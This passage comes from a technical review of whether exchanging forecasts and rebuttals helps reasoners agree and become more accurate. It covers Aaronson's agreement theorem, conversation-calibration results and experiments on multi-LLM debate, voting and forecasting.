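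The proof uses the fact that any rational reviser's expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). When Bob hears Alice's number and announces his own, the movement is the gap between the two numbers. As long as the parties are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each announcement lowers expected uncertainty by at least δε². Uncertainty starts at no more than 0.25 and can't fall below zero, so this can continue for at most 0.25/(δε²) announcements. Aaronson's bound is four times larger because it uses a looser cap of 1 instead of 0.25.

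Aaronson constructed a case in which announcing probabilities takes almost 1/ε² steps, because every announcement resolves one disagreement and creates another. A different protocol needs only two short messages. The parties send each other some of their underlying evidence, with gradually increasing noise, instead of announcing their expectations.

The theorem concerns only agreement. "Whether the agents' expectations agree with external reality is irrelevant," Aaronson writes, and two parties who both ignored their evidence and announced 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message. The probability of 1 − δ is also calculated from the parties' own prior. If that prior is badly wrong, the cases that arise may be ones they considered extremely unlikely, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those cases.

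### Calibration instead of perfect rationality

No model, human or artificial, can do the calculations that these theorems assume. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a condition that one can check against outcomes. Two parties, such as a doctor and a predictive model, discuss a long series of questions, and learn the answer to each one after discussing it. A party is *conversation-calibrated* if its forecasts match the observed frequencies even after sorting the questions by what the other party had just announced. For a reviser, this means that for every pair of numbers v and v′,

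Σ (v − y) = 0,

where the sum covers all the questions on which the reviser announced v straight after the challenger announced v′, and y is the outcome. The condition applies separately at each step of the conversation. The formal version allows small errors and groups similar values of v′ together.

Suppose the challenger announces 0.30 and the reviser answers 0.60 on 100 questions. Conversation calibration requires 60 of those events to happen. The challenger's average Brier score is then 0.33 and the reviser's is 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between the two forecasts. If the reviser had picked 0.60 as a compromise and only 40 of the events happened, its score would be 0.28, worse than the challenger's 0.25.

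Every substantial disagreement between conversation-calibrated parties therefore improves accuracy, which can improve only by a limited amount. Collina and colleagues use this to prove that, given enough questions, the parties' predictions come within ε of each other on at least a fraction 1 − δ of them after at most 2/(δε²) announcements. The theorem assumes neither a common prior nor anything about where the questions come from. Rational parties with a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated, so the theorem also covers Aaronson's case, up to a constant factor.

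It also contains a guarantee that accuracy improves. If at least a share δ of conversations last k announcements, the average squared error after k announcements is at least about kδε² lower than that of either party's first announcement. An error term, which shrinks as the number of questions grows, reduces this gain. With ε and δ both at 0.10, the guaranteed gain is about 0.001 per announcement, or 0.01 after ten.

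Any existing model can take part, because an algorithm can use the outcomes of past questions to adjust the model's announcements until they are conversation-calibrated. On the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) questions suffice for this, which is a very large number.

| Tolerance ε | Share δ that may still disagree | Most announcements, Aaronson | Most announcements, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* | Questions, order of magnitude |
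|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 64 | 128 | 260,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 64 billion |

These are worst-case limits. Debating models usually agree within a few rounds, which is consistent with the theorems but would also happen if the models simply deferred to each other.

The accuracy guarantee compares the final forecasts only with each party's first announcement. This leaves a gap for repeated rebuttal, because an average of independent first answers may be better than both. The guarantee also does not ensure that the parties reach the pooled answer. The two parties with the coins are perfectly conversation-calibrated, yet they agree immediately at 0.5.

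*Collaborative Prediction* addresses the pooled answer by strengthening the condition on each party to *no conversation swap regret*. This condition again groups the questions by the last two announcements. In each group, the party must predict at least as well as every rule in a chosen class of rules that use only its own evidence. The class might contain all linear rules, which add up the pieces of evidence with fixed weights.

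A second condition, called *weak learning*, requires that whenever some rule using both parties' evidence would beat a constant forecast, some rule using only one party's evidence would also beat it, at least slightly. When both conditions hold and the conversations are long enough, the final forecasts are on average about as accurate as the best rule that uses both parties' evidence, even though the parties exchange only predictions.

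Linear rules satisfy the weak-learning condition, so the parties can match the best linear rule on their pooled evidence. This doesn't help in the coin example, where the best linear rule is to say 0.5 every time, which the parties already do. The rule "check whether the coins match" isn't linear, and adding it to the pooled class breaks the condition, since neither coin alone helps predict the answer. Collina and colleagues prove that without the condition, there are always cases in which both parties do as well as they can with their own evidence and still miss a better pooled rule.

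They also construct a case in which the best predictions from Alice's evidence, Bob's evidence and the pooled evidence are all linear, but no function of Alice's and Bob's separate predictions, such as a mean or median, is as accurate as the pooled prediction. This gives a theoretical reason to expect that repeated exchange can sometimes be more accurate than an aggregate of independent first answers, as long as the parties have different evidence.

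### Do language models meet the conditions?

In many debate experiments, the models have the same evidence. Copies of one model nearly share a prior, and if they all read the same question and articles, they have no private information to exchange. Ideal reasoners with the same prior and evidence would give the same number from the start. The copies disagree because of random sampling or because one of them has overlooked something. The theorems about ideal reasoners don't cover a party that hasn't yet thought of an argument, but the calibration theorems do, because they make no assumption about how the parties arrive at their numbers.

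The theorems also assume that the parties announce what they believe. When an experimenter tells a challenger to oppose the reviser, the challenger is not doing this, so the theorems do not apply to the numbers it gives.

Different models may have different priors. Aaronson points out that a common prior would make a conversation unusual. If Alice and Bob share a prior, and Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice answers 90%, she should expect his next estimate to average 90%. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to meet her halfway. Kartik and colleagues showed that with different priors, she should expect him to move only part of the way. In the tram example, the reviser went from 0.80 to 0.60 against a challenger at 0.30, which looks more like the result of different priors.

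The most direct test of calibration comes from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. They begin with a yes-or-no puzzle in which Alice holds two facts and Bob holds one. The correct probability of "yes" starts at 0.50, and Alice's first fact moves it to 0.70 or 0.30. Bob's fact then moves it by 0.15 and Alice's second fact by 0.10, up or down depending on the earlier facts. If they announce only "yes" or "no", Alice says "yes" at 0.70, and Bob says "yes" whether his fact takes him to 0.85 or to 0.55. She learns nothing from his answer, and in a quarter of cases they settle on an answer that the three facts together don't support. If they announce probabilities, Alice can infer Bob's fact from his number and work out the correct probability.

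This works only if Bob's number is accurate. Shi and colleagues model a biased announcement as

0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(p′ − 0.5),

where p is the speaker's real probability and p′ is the number the other party has just announced. A value of c above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ means that the speaker drifts towards the other party's view whatever the evidence. With c = 0.8 and λ = 1, Bob's real probability of 0.55 comes out as 0.74 after Alice's 0.70. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, and 0.74 is closer to 0.85, so she draws exactly the wrong conclusion about his fact. A consistent bias is repairable, however. Bob's 0.85 would have come out as 0.98, so someone who has seen enough past exchanges can learn that 0.74 means 0.55.

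Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of language models small mazes to solve. Each model's map hid half of the cells, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The models exchanged either a proposed next move or a probability for each possible move. Stating probabilities worked slightly better than proposing a move for GPT-4.1-mini, but no better, and sometimes worse, for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers also trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each model's stated probabilities, using those probabilities and the previous message. With every model, pairs solved at least twice as many mazes after four rounds with the corrected probabilities as with the raw ones.

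Part of that gain came from the layout of the mazes rather than from better communication. The mazes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better.

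GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's full response, including its reasoning. The task was not beyond GPT-5.4-nano, which solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole maze itself. Chu and Shen's models, by contrast, did very well with facts from their partners, which came as short labelled entries. This format probably made it easier for the models to find what they needed, which suggests that a rebuttal should state its facts briefly and separately from the argument built on them.

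Correcting the announced probabilities can't replace sharing evidence. The correction in the maze experiment used only the probabilities the models announced, so it could not recover evidence that those probabilities left out. If both parties announce 0.5 about their coins, there is no bias to remove, and they still can't find the answer unless one of them says what it saw.

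## Does accuracy rise from round to round on questions with known answers?

Most experiments on repeated exchange use arithmetic, exam questions and other problems with known answers, because researchers can score the answers immediately. Early results favoured debate. In 2023, Du and colleagues ran two-round debates among three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and compared the debates' answers with single answers and majority votes.

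| Task | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| School maths | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 36.0% | 45.2% |

On arithmetic, accuracy rose with each added round of debate. Debate also beat voting on all four tasks. In some debates, every copy of the model started with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which it couldn't have reached by voting on the starting answers.

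However, debate had an advantage in this comparison because each debate used at least twice as many answers as a vote. On school maths and exam questions, the margins of error were about four points, as large as debate's lead over voting.

The way a program extracts answers from a model's responses can also change whether debate or voting scores higher. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li tested Qwen2.5-7B on school maths using Du and colleagues' extraction method, and debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the model to end with its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The older method had marked many correct answers wrong, more often for voting than for debate.

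### Five copies and seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues then compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and people's preferences between chatbot replies. In the debates, five copies of a model answered independently, spent two, three or five rounds reading one another's answers and revising their own, and then voted. The baseline was a vote over the five initial answers.

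| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote over first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Two rounds of debate gave better accuracy than a single answer, but accuracy fell with further rounds. After three rounds, Qwen was less accurate than one copy answering alone. Voting, which needed no exchange between copies, was more accurate than debates of every length.

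Qwen's average depends heavily on the two tasks that require a number. On arithmetic, voting got 99% and two-round debate got 76%. On the five multiple-choice tasks, Qwen averaged slightly higher with debate than with voting, 70.3% against 69.1%. Llama averaged slightly lower with debate on those tasks, 64.7% against 66.1%. Each task had only 126 to 300 questions, so gaps this small could be due to chance. In these results, debate rarely did better than voting and sometimes did much worse.

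Both models are small. Choi and colleagues also ran partial checks on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and on GPT-4, where two-round debate and voting scored within about a point of each other on every task. None of these models is close to today's best, so the results don't settle how much a far stronger model could gain from reading a rebuttal.

### Why the expected belief stays constant

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Each copy's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. If the list is 2, 1, 1 and the first answer is correct, the copy's belief in the correct answer is 2/4, or 0.5.

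To answer a question, the copy first draws a set of probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Across both draws, the chance of each answer equals its share of the list, so this copy answers correctly half the time.

After reading the group's answers, including its own, the copy adds 1 to the matching number for each answer. If three of five answers are correct, its belief rises to (2 + 3)/(4 + 5) = 0.56, and if only two are correct, it falls to 0.44.

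To find the average change, let p be the copy's belief in the correct answer, S the total of its list, n the number of answers it reads, and p̄ the average belief of the copies that gave those answers. The correct answer's number starts at Sp and grows on average by np̄, because each copy answers correctly with a probability equal to its belief. The total grows by n. The expected new belief is therefore

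(Sp + np̄)/(S + n).

If p̄ equals p, this simplifies to p. The expected belief in the correct answer then stays the same from round to round, so the belief is a martingale.

Beliefs in this model still settle down, but they get no closer to the truth. The five answers added each round make up 5/9 of the new total in the first round, 5/14 in the second and 5/19 in the third. Each copy therefore moves less each round and ends up near a value that depends largely on which answers happened to come up early.

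Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when it leaves the average accuracy of the copies unchanged. Five independent copies that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose debate moves their shared belief in the correct answer from 0.70 to either 0.90 or 0.50, with equal probability. The copies are still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority is right 99% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, an average of 75%, down from 84% without debate.

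### When the condition holds

The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies whose answers it reads, including itself. This holds if the copies start out identical and all read one another's answers, because they then add the same numbers to the same lists and stay identical.

When the models differ, each one's expected belief can change from round to round. Suppose two models have beliefs of 0.40 and 0.80, each with a list that totals 4, and each reads both answers. By the formula, the weaker model rises to an expected 0.47 and the stronger one falls to 0.73, so their average is still 0.60. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's average belief stays constant whenever everyone reads everyone else and all the lists have the same total. Under these rules, mixing different models can make some of them more accurate, but it can't raise the group's average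 accuracy.

In the debate model, the average belief in the correct answer does not rise. This result is stronger than the martingale property of a rational reviser, whose belief in a true claim still rises on average when the evidence is useful.

This is because the other copies' answers contain no new information, since they are random draws from a belief the reviser already has. If a copy's belief in an answer is 0.5, identical copies will give that answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. Each answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a rational reviser would ignore it. The copies in the model do apply Bayes' rule, but they use it to estimate how often the group gives each answer, not which answer is correct.

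The model also leaves out the content of arguments. If one copy points out that another forgot to carry a digit, the model includes only the answer given with that remark. The theorem therefore describes debates in which the parties count answers and learn nothing else. Only empirical evidence can show whether real debates work this way.

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the model's copies over five rounds of debate, and on most tasks it barely changed. They also ran the next round of some formal logic debates five times, and average accuracy never differed from the previous round's by more than 2.3 percentage points.

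Qwen was an exception on formal logic, where its average accuracy fell from 49% to 40% between the first round and the fifth. The series also appears to start after the first exchange, so it leaves out a large drop in arithmetic accuracy, from 81% for single copies of Qwen answering alone to an average of 54% in round one of the debates. That drop is too large to be random drift around a constant average, so the constant-average model describes the later rounds better than the step from independent answers to the first revision.

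### Convergence to the majority

A different model of debate predicts that groups will move towards whatever most members already think. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that a language model first infers an underlying idea, or *concept*, and then writes an answer that expresses it. When the model has read other answers, the weight it gives a concept is proportional to

(prior weight) × (fit with the question) × (fit with answer 1) × … × (fit with answer n).

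Each additional answer multiplies the weight again. Suppose the question and prior together favour the right concept by 4 to 1, but the model reads three wrong answers, each twice as likely under a mistaken concept. The odds become 4 × ½ × ½ × ½, which favours the mistaken concept by 2 to 1. If all three answers came from the same misunderstanding, they should count roughly once, and the right concept would still be ahead by 2 to 1. Counting them separately is the same mistake as counting a repeated rebuttal as new evidence.

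Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, a single concept comes to determine the next answer, regardless of the question. When the models are identical, the chance that a round changes the favoured concept approaches zero as the group grows. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more of the models share a misconception. Adding models doesn't help if they learned the same error from similar training data.

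One proposed remedy is to show the models only a varied subset of the answers before each round, so that repeated answers have less influence. Another is to have a model look for misconceptions in the answers and refute them, which is close to what a challenger does.

### Two reasoning models that corrected each other

The clearest evidence of large gains comes from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), which used a procedure much like repeated rebuttal. It paired Qwen3-32B with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Both are open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pair answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Some were about correlations, some were about the effects of interventions, and the hardest were counterfactual, such as whether a student would have scored lower without coffee.

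One model, chosen at random, answered first. The other read its answer and short explanation and looked for flaws, but could agree. If the second model disagreed, the first could defend or change its answer, and the second then had a final reply.

| Accuracy | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 84.2% | 89.4% | 78.0% | 87.5% |
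| Correlations | 93.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | 94.6% |
| Counterfactuals | 71.5% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 80.0% |

When the models disagreed, debate changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. DeepSeek's model conceded more often, while Qwen3 was better at defending correct answers. This may be partly because DeepSeek's model argued so little. Its median reply during debate was 249 characters long, compared with 739 for Qwen3, and more than a fifth of DeepSeek's replies were no longer than 100 characters.

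DeepSeek's model, the weaker of the two, reached 87.5% accuracy. Adopting Qwen3's answers would have brought it only to about 84%, Qwen3's accuracy on its own, so the gains can't come from that alone. The counting model doesn't explain them either, since it predicts that the pair's average accuracy would stay at about 81%.

Pooling might explain them, however. Each disputed question received at least three attempts, and a vote over three independent answers that are each right 81% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. Models share some errors, so an actual vote would do worse, but Vamosi and Forkert did not run one. The experiment also had no condition in which a model reconsidered its answer alone, a comparison that matters for judging overshoot. It used only one pair of models. Both may have seen the questions in training, since the test dates from 2023, though that would affect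 their starting accuracy more obviously than the gain from debate.

Causal questions may suit rebuttal particularly well. Mistaking a correlation for a cause is a specific error that an opponent can point out and the model can check, whereas a count of answers would not identify it.

More rounds would have added little. The models agreed at once on 93% of the 10,112 correlation questions and still disagreed at the end on only 148. In early trials, going beyond four turns brought little benefit.

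### Helping correct answers spread

If debate fails because right and wrong answers spread equally easily, one solution is to favor the right ones. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this could help by running an "oracle" version of their debates, in which a copy that had given the correct answer could never change it. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, six percentage points above voting.

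Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. It also gives only a loose upper limit, because copies that guess again every round and keep only their correct guesses will improve even if they learn nothing from each other.

Two usable versions substituted the majority's answer for the correct one. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority. In the other, each copy adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds they scored 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from a majority vote on the initial answers.

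### Diverse first answers and shared confidence

A group of models is more likely to find the right answer if at least one of its starting answers is correct. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten first answers instead of five and started each debate with the set of five that had the most distinct answers. This raised the share of debates with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

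They also had the copies state their confidence from 0 to 10. In their version of the counting model, an answer adds its confidence to the list instead of 1. If five copies start with a belief of 0.50 in the correct answer and lists that total 4, and right answers add 0.8 while wrong ones add 0.5, the expected belief after one round is about 0.55. Zhu and colleagues prove that this belief rises whenever right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones. It would fall if wrong answers came with more confidence.

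Untrained models may not meet this condition. Vamosi and Forkert's models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and they conceded more often to more confident opponents. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to train the copies to state their confidence accurately and to use one another's confidence when revising. Their results below are averaged over six benchmarks.

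| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from diverse first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

With both changes, a method that had lost to voting narrowly beat it. But the diverse start required ten first answers, and the comparison vote came from untrained copies. The training may have improved the models' answers as well as their use of confidence. With a diverse start and similar training that left out confidence, debate scored 74.0% and 70.0%, so confidence itself seems to have added two points for Qwen and about one for Llama.

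Natural variation in the diversity of first answers had very little relation to the gain from debate. Across 26,624 ordinary debates per model, the correlation between the two was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in gains.

### Predicting what the others will say

When most of a group shares a misconception, a lone member with the right answer may also know what mistake the others are making. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called AceMAD. In each round, every copy privately states its belief over the possible answers and predicts the average belief of the others. The copy's score is 1 minus the squared distance between its prediction and the actual average. The program multiplies the copy's weight by e^(2 × score), and the final decision uses the squares of the weights.

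Suppose four copies assign 100% probability to the same wrong answer and predict that every other copy will too, while a fifth assigns 100% to the right answer and predicts that the other four will choose the wrong one. The fifth predicts its peers perfectly and scores 1. Each of the four scores 0.875, because only three of its four peers support the wrong answer. If no copy revises its answer or predictions, the fifth's squared weight after three rounds is about 4.5 times that of each of the others, enough to outvote all four together.

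However, the score does not depend on the correct answer, so a lone copy with a wrong answer would win in the same way if it correctly predicted that the others would disagree. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that AceMAD moves the group towards the truth, but their proof assumes that the member with the right answer predicts the others better than they predict one another.

The choice of test questions also favoured the method. The researchers kept only questions that a single model had answered correctly at most once in five attempts. The majority is usually wrong on such questions, so a rule that gives dissenters more weight has an advantage. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was 19.0% for voting, 28.6% for ordinary debate and 43.3% for three rounds of AceMAD. The paper's main table gives the last figure as 49.9%, but the six scores beside it average 43.3%. A version that weighted copies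 only by their own beliefs, and not by their predictions about others, scored 34.0%, so the predictions did contribute.

More rounds could undo the gains. With a much larger Qwen3 model, AceMAD averaged 62.7% after two rounds, 60.6% after three and 53.0% after five, about the same as the 52.8% for a single answer. On medical questions, its accuracy dropped from 69.7% after two rounds to 27.1% after three. To show that the method is more generally useful, researchers would have to test it on questions where the majority is usually right, because a user doesn't know in advance whether the majority will be right.

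### Training models to judge an argument

The most direct approach is to make models better at telling good reasoning from bad. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the counting model for a copy's *private critique*, its own judgement after reading the others' reasoning. The copy still counts answers, but it also adds an amount m to its list, divided among the answers according to that judgement.

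Let δ be the amount the critique adds to the correct answer, on average, beyond the mp it would add if it merely followed the copy's existing belief. The expected belief then rises in each round by

δ/(S + m + n),

where S is the total of the list before the round. If δ is zero, the martingale returns. If the critique tends to favour wrong answers, accuracy falls.

For example, a copy might have a belief of 0.50 and a list that totals 4. If a critique adds 1 to the list, with 0.7 of that going to the correct answer, δ is 0.2. With five answers to read, the copy's expected belief rises by 0.020 in the first round and, if δ stays the same, by 0.013 in the second and 0.009 in the third. Even a consistently useful critique has less effect each round because the list keeps growing. The copies' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. By the paper's formula, five voters whose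 answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent voters.

To improve the critique, Liu, Chen and colleagues had a model solve each training problem several times. They showed it two of its own solutions, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and asked for a final answer. They rewarded correct answers both before and after this comparison. The control models received ordinary reinforcement learning on the same maths problems. The table gives averages over four maths benchmarks, with five copies of each model and one exchange.

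| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Debate training: vote | Debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

With ordinary training, one exchange changed accuracy by less than a point. After debate training, one exchange raised accuracy 1.7 to 4.9 points above that of a vote by the same trained copies, with the largest gain for the largest model. This comparison is fairer than one with untrained voters because it separates the benefit of the exchange from the improvement in first answers. But on three of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, as the formula and the growing similarity of the answers would suggest.

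A larger vote did better still. When the debate-trained Qwen3-8B answered each question 32 times, or four times on the easiest benchmark, the majority answer was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for debate. The comparison is uneven, because most of these votes used about three times as many answers as the ten in a debate. On the easiest benchmark, though, a four-answer vote was right 88.4% of the time, about the same as the 88.2% for a ten-answer debate.

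## Does rebuttal improve forecasts of future events?

A rebuttal to a forecast can supply a fact that the reviser lacked, correct its reading of the question, or show that it gave some fact too much weight. But a forecast of 0.70 usually contains no mistake that the reviser can check the way it could check an arithmetic mistake, and neither model can look up the answer because the event hasn't been resolved yet.

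### Three models, 202 questions and one revision

The most direct evidence comes from Schneider and Schramm, who had groups of three models revise their forecasts once after reading one another's. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others contained three copies of one of these models. In the revision prompt, Schneider and Schramm asked each model which arguments it had missed and whether they were convincing, and told it that it did not have to change its forecast. They did not assign any model to oppose another, so the experiment tested criticism among peers.

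Schneider and Schramm also varied the background information. For each question, Gemini condensed human forecasters' comments on Metaculus into three separate pieces. Either every model received all three pieces, or each model received a different one. The table compares the median forecast before and after the exchange. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the exchange had no effect.

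| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 | −0.008 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 | +0.007 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 | +0.001 |

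The gain for different models is small. Log loss falls from 0.501 to 0.481, the same as if a forecaster had raised the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.606 to 0.618 on every question.

The evidence for this effect is also weak. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting the p-values. If the exchange did nothing in any condition and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower. A standard correction for four tests requires a p-value of 0.0125 or lower, and neither the log-loss result nor the matching Brier result (p = 0.014) meets it. In the effect's favour, the change was almost the same size when the information was divided, though the data in that condition were much noisier and the test could reliably have detected only an effect of about 0.047 or more.

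Gemini accounts for most of the result for copies. Its log loss rose by 0.052 when the copies had the same information and by 0.047 when the information was divided among them. The changes for GPT-5 and Claude were all smaller than 0.02, and most were improvements. Each model's copies answered only 67 or 68 questions, so none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The lack of a gain fits the theorem that identical copies don't become more accurate by counting one another's answers, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

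The choice of model seems to affect accuracy far more than deliberation does. Without any exchange, the median forecast of three Claude copies had a log loss of 0.437, compared with 0.651 for Gemini. This gap is ten times the gain from deliberation, but part of it may be luck because the two sets of copies answered different questions.

Some of the gain might also have come from making more forecasts, since the revised medians took six model calls and the initial ones took three. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that averages forecasts from several agents and found that the Brier score fell sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to fifteen. A median of six independent forecasts would therefore probably have beaten a median of three, though perhaps by less than the revised medians did.

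Schneider and Schramm expected the exchange to help most when each model had different information. It didn't, probably because the extra information was of little use. Models given all three pieces of information did not make significantly better first forecasts than models given none. For a question about whether weekly US jobless claims would exceed 220,000, one piece reported that claims had reached 247,000 three weeks earlier, and another listed the states with the largest increases and decreases. A model with the first piece would have gained almost nothing from the second. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much models gain by pooling useful facts.

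The high accuracy of some simulated expert panels doesn't show whether rebuttal improves forecasts either. *Scalable Delphi* had panels of five personas estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For two frontier models, the correlation between estimates and measured success rates was 0.91 to 0.98. But these panels answered only once. Panels revised their estimates only in the comparisons with human experts, where nobody knows the right answer. The estimates also depended heavily on knowing the names of the agents and the benchmark. When the researchers hid them, the correlation on one benchmark fell from 0.92 to −0.40.

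### Giving each model different evidence

Models have new information to exchange if each is given some evidence that the others lack. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, divide evidence this way with a system called InfoDelphi. They tested it on 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 short document extracts. A program ranks the extracts by how well they match the question, gives the top half to all three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, and deals out the rest in turn. With 30 extracts, each copy reads fifteen shared ones and five that no other copy has. The copies make forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

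The case for dividing evidence is that it makes the copies' errors less alike. Suppose each copy's error is a weighted sum of a part that comes from the shared extracts, with weight ρ, and an independent part that comes from its private ones, with weight 1 − ρ. If both parts have the same variance, the correlation between two copies' errors is

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²).

The correlation between forecast errors is 1 when all the evidence is shared and 0.5 when half of it is. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of three forecasts has two-thirds of the error variance of a single forecast. At a correlation of 1, averaging does not reduce the variance. These figures assume that the unshared evidence is independent, which is optimistic because news reports about one event often repeat each other.

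InfoDelphi then averages the final forecasts on the log-odds scale, giving more weight to extreme ones. A forecast of 0.99 counts 3.3 times as much as one of 0.80. Li, Tao and colleagues changed one component at a time and also ran simpler methods.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| InfoDelphi, one exchange | 0.178 |
| Private extracts dealt out at random | 0.188 |
| All evidence shared | 0.193 |
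| Plain average at the end | 0.196 |
| Two exchanges instead of one | 0.196 |
| No exchange | 0.206 |
| Exchange of forecasts without reasons | 0.211 |
| Ordinary debate (all evidence shared, plain average) | 0.202 |
| One copy, all the evidence | 0.216 |
| One copy, no evidence | 0.201 |

InfoDelphi's score of 0.178 is 12% better than that of ordinary debate and 18% better than that of a single copy of the model that read every document. It is 11% better than that of a copy that read no documents, which surprisingly did better than the copy that read them all.

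According to the paper's abstract, most of the benefit of deliberation disappears without divided evidence, but the reported scores suggest that only about half does. Deliberation improved the score by 0.028, from 0.206 to 0.178, and sharing all the evidence worsened it by 0.015, to 0.193. Even this may overstate the effect of dividing the evidence. When Li, Tao and colleagues ran the full system three times, its average score was 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is hard to distinguish from 0.193. With a plain average at the end, divided evidence scored 0.196 and ordinary debate 0.202.

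There is better evidence that the exchange itself helps. Over three runs, it improved the average score from 0.208 to 0.189 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.184 to 0.163 for DeepSeek-V3.2, with a smaller gain for Llama 4 Scout. It helped only when the copies could read one another's reasons. Exchanging forecasts without reasons was slightly worse than exchanging nothing, which suggests that the copies were responding to facts and arguments, not just to each other's numbers.

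One question was whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a cryptocurrency sale. Two copies had reports of a record-breaking, oversubscribed sale and gave probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93. The third had the official sale page, which put commitments at $276 million, and gave 0.01. After one exchange, all three gave 0.01. A majority vote or a median of the first forecasts would have been badly wrong, so exchange can beat aggregating independent forecasts in cases like this.

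This setup is also closer to looking up an answer than to forecasting. The extracts could date from any time before a question resolved, and for some questions they nearly gave the answer. A question about Ethereum's price during one week came with reports of its price that same week. On a question about a cryptocurrency sale, one copy of the model cited a market page showing that the question had already resolved as "No". A rebuttal that quotes the answer will naturally be effective, but it is less clear how much exchange would help with events still weeks away.

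Exchanging reasons makes forecasts worse when all the private evidence points the same wrong way. When asked whether Israel would strike Iran by 30 November, every copy of the model had reports of strikes the previous June and gave a probability of 0.98. After reading one another's reasons, the copies gave 0.995 to 0.998. The market resolved as "No", probably because the June strikes didn't count under its rules. The Brier score barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.99, but log loss rose from 3.9 to 5.5.

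### When the important fact never comes up

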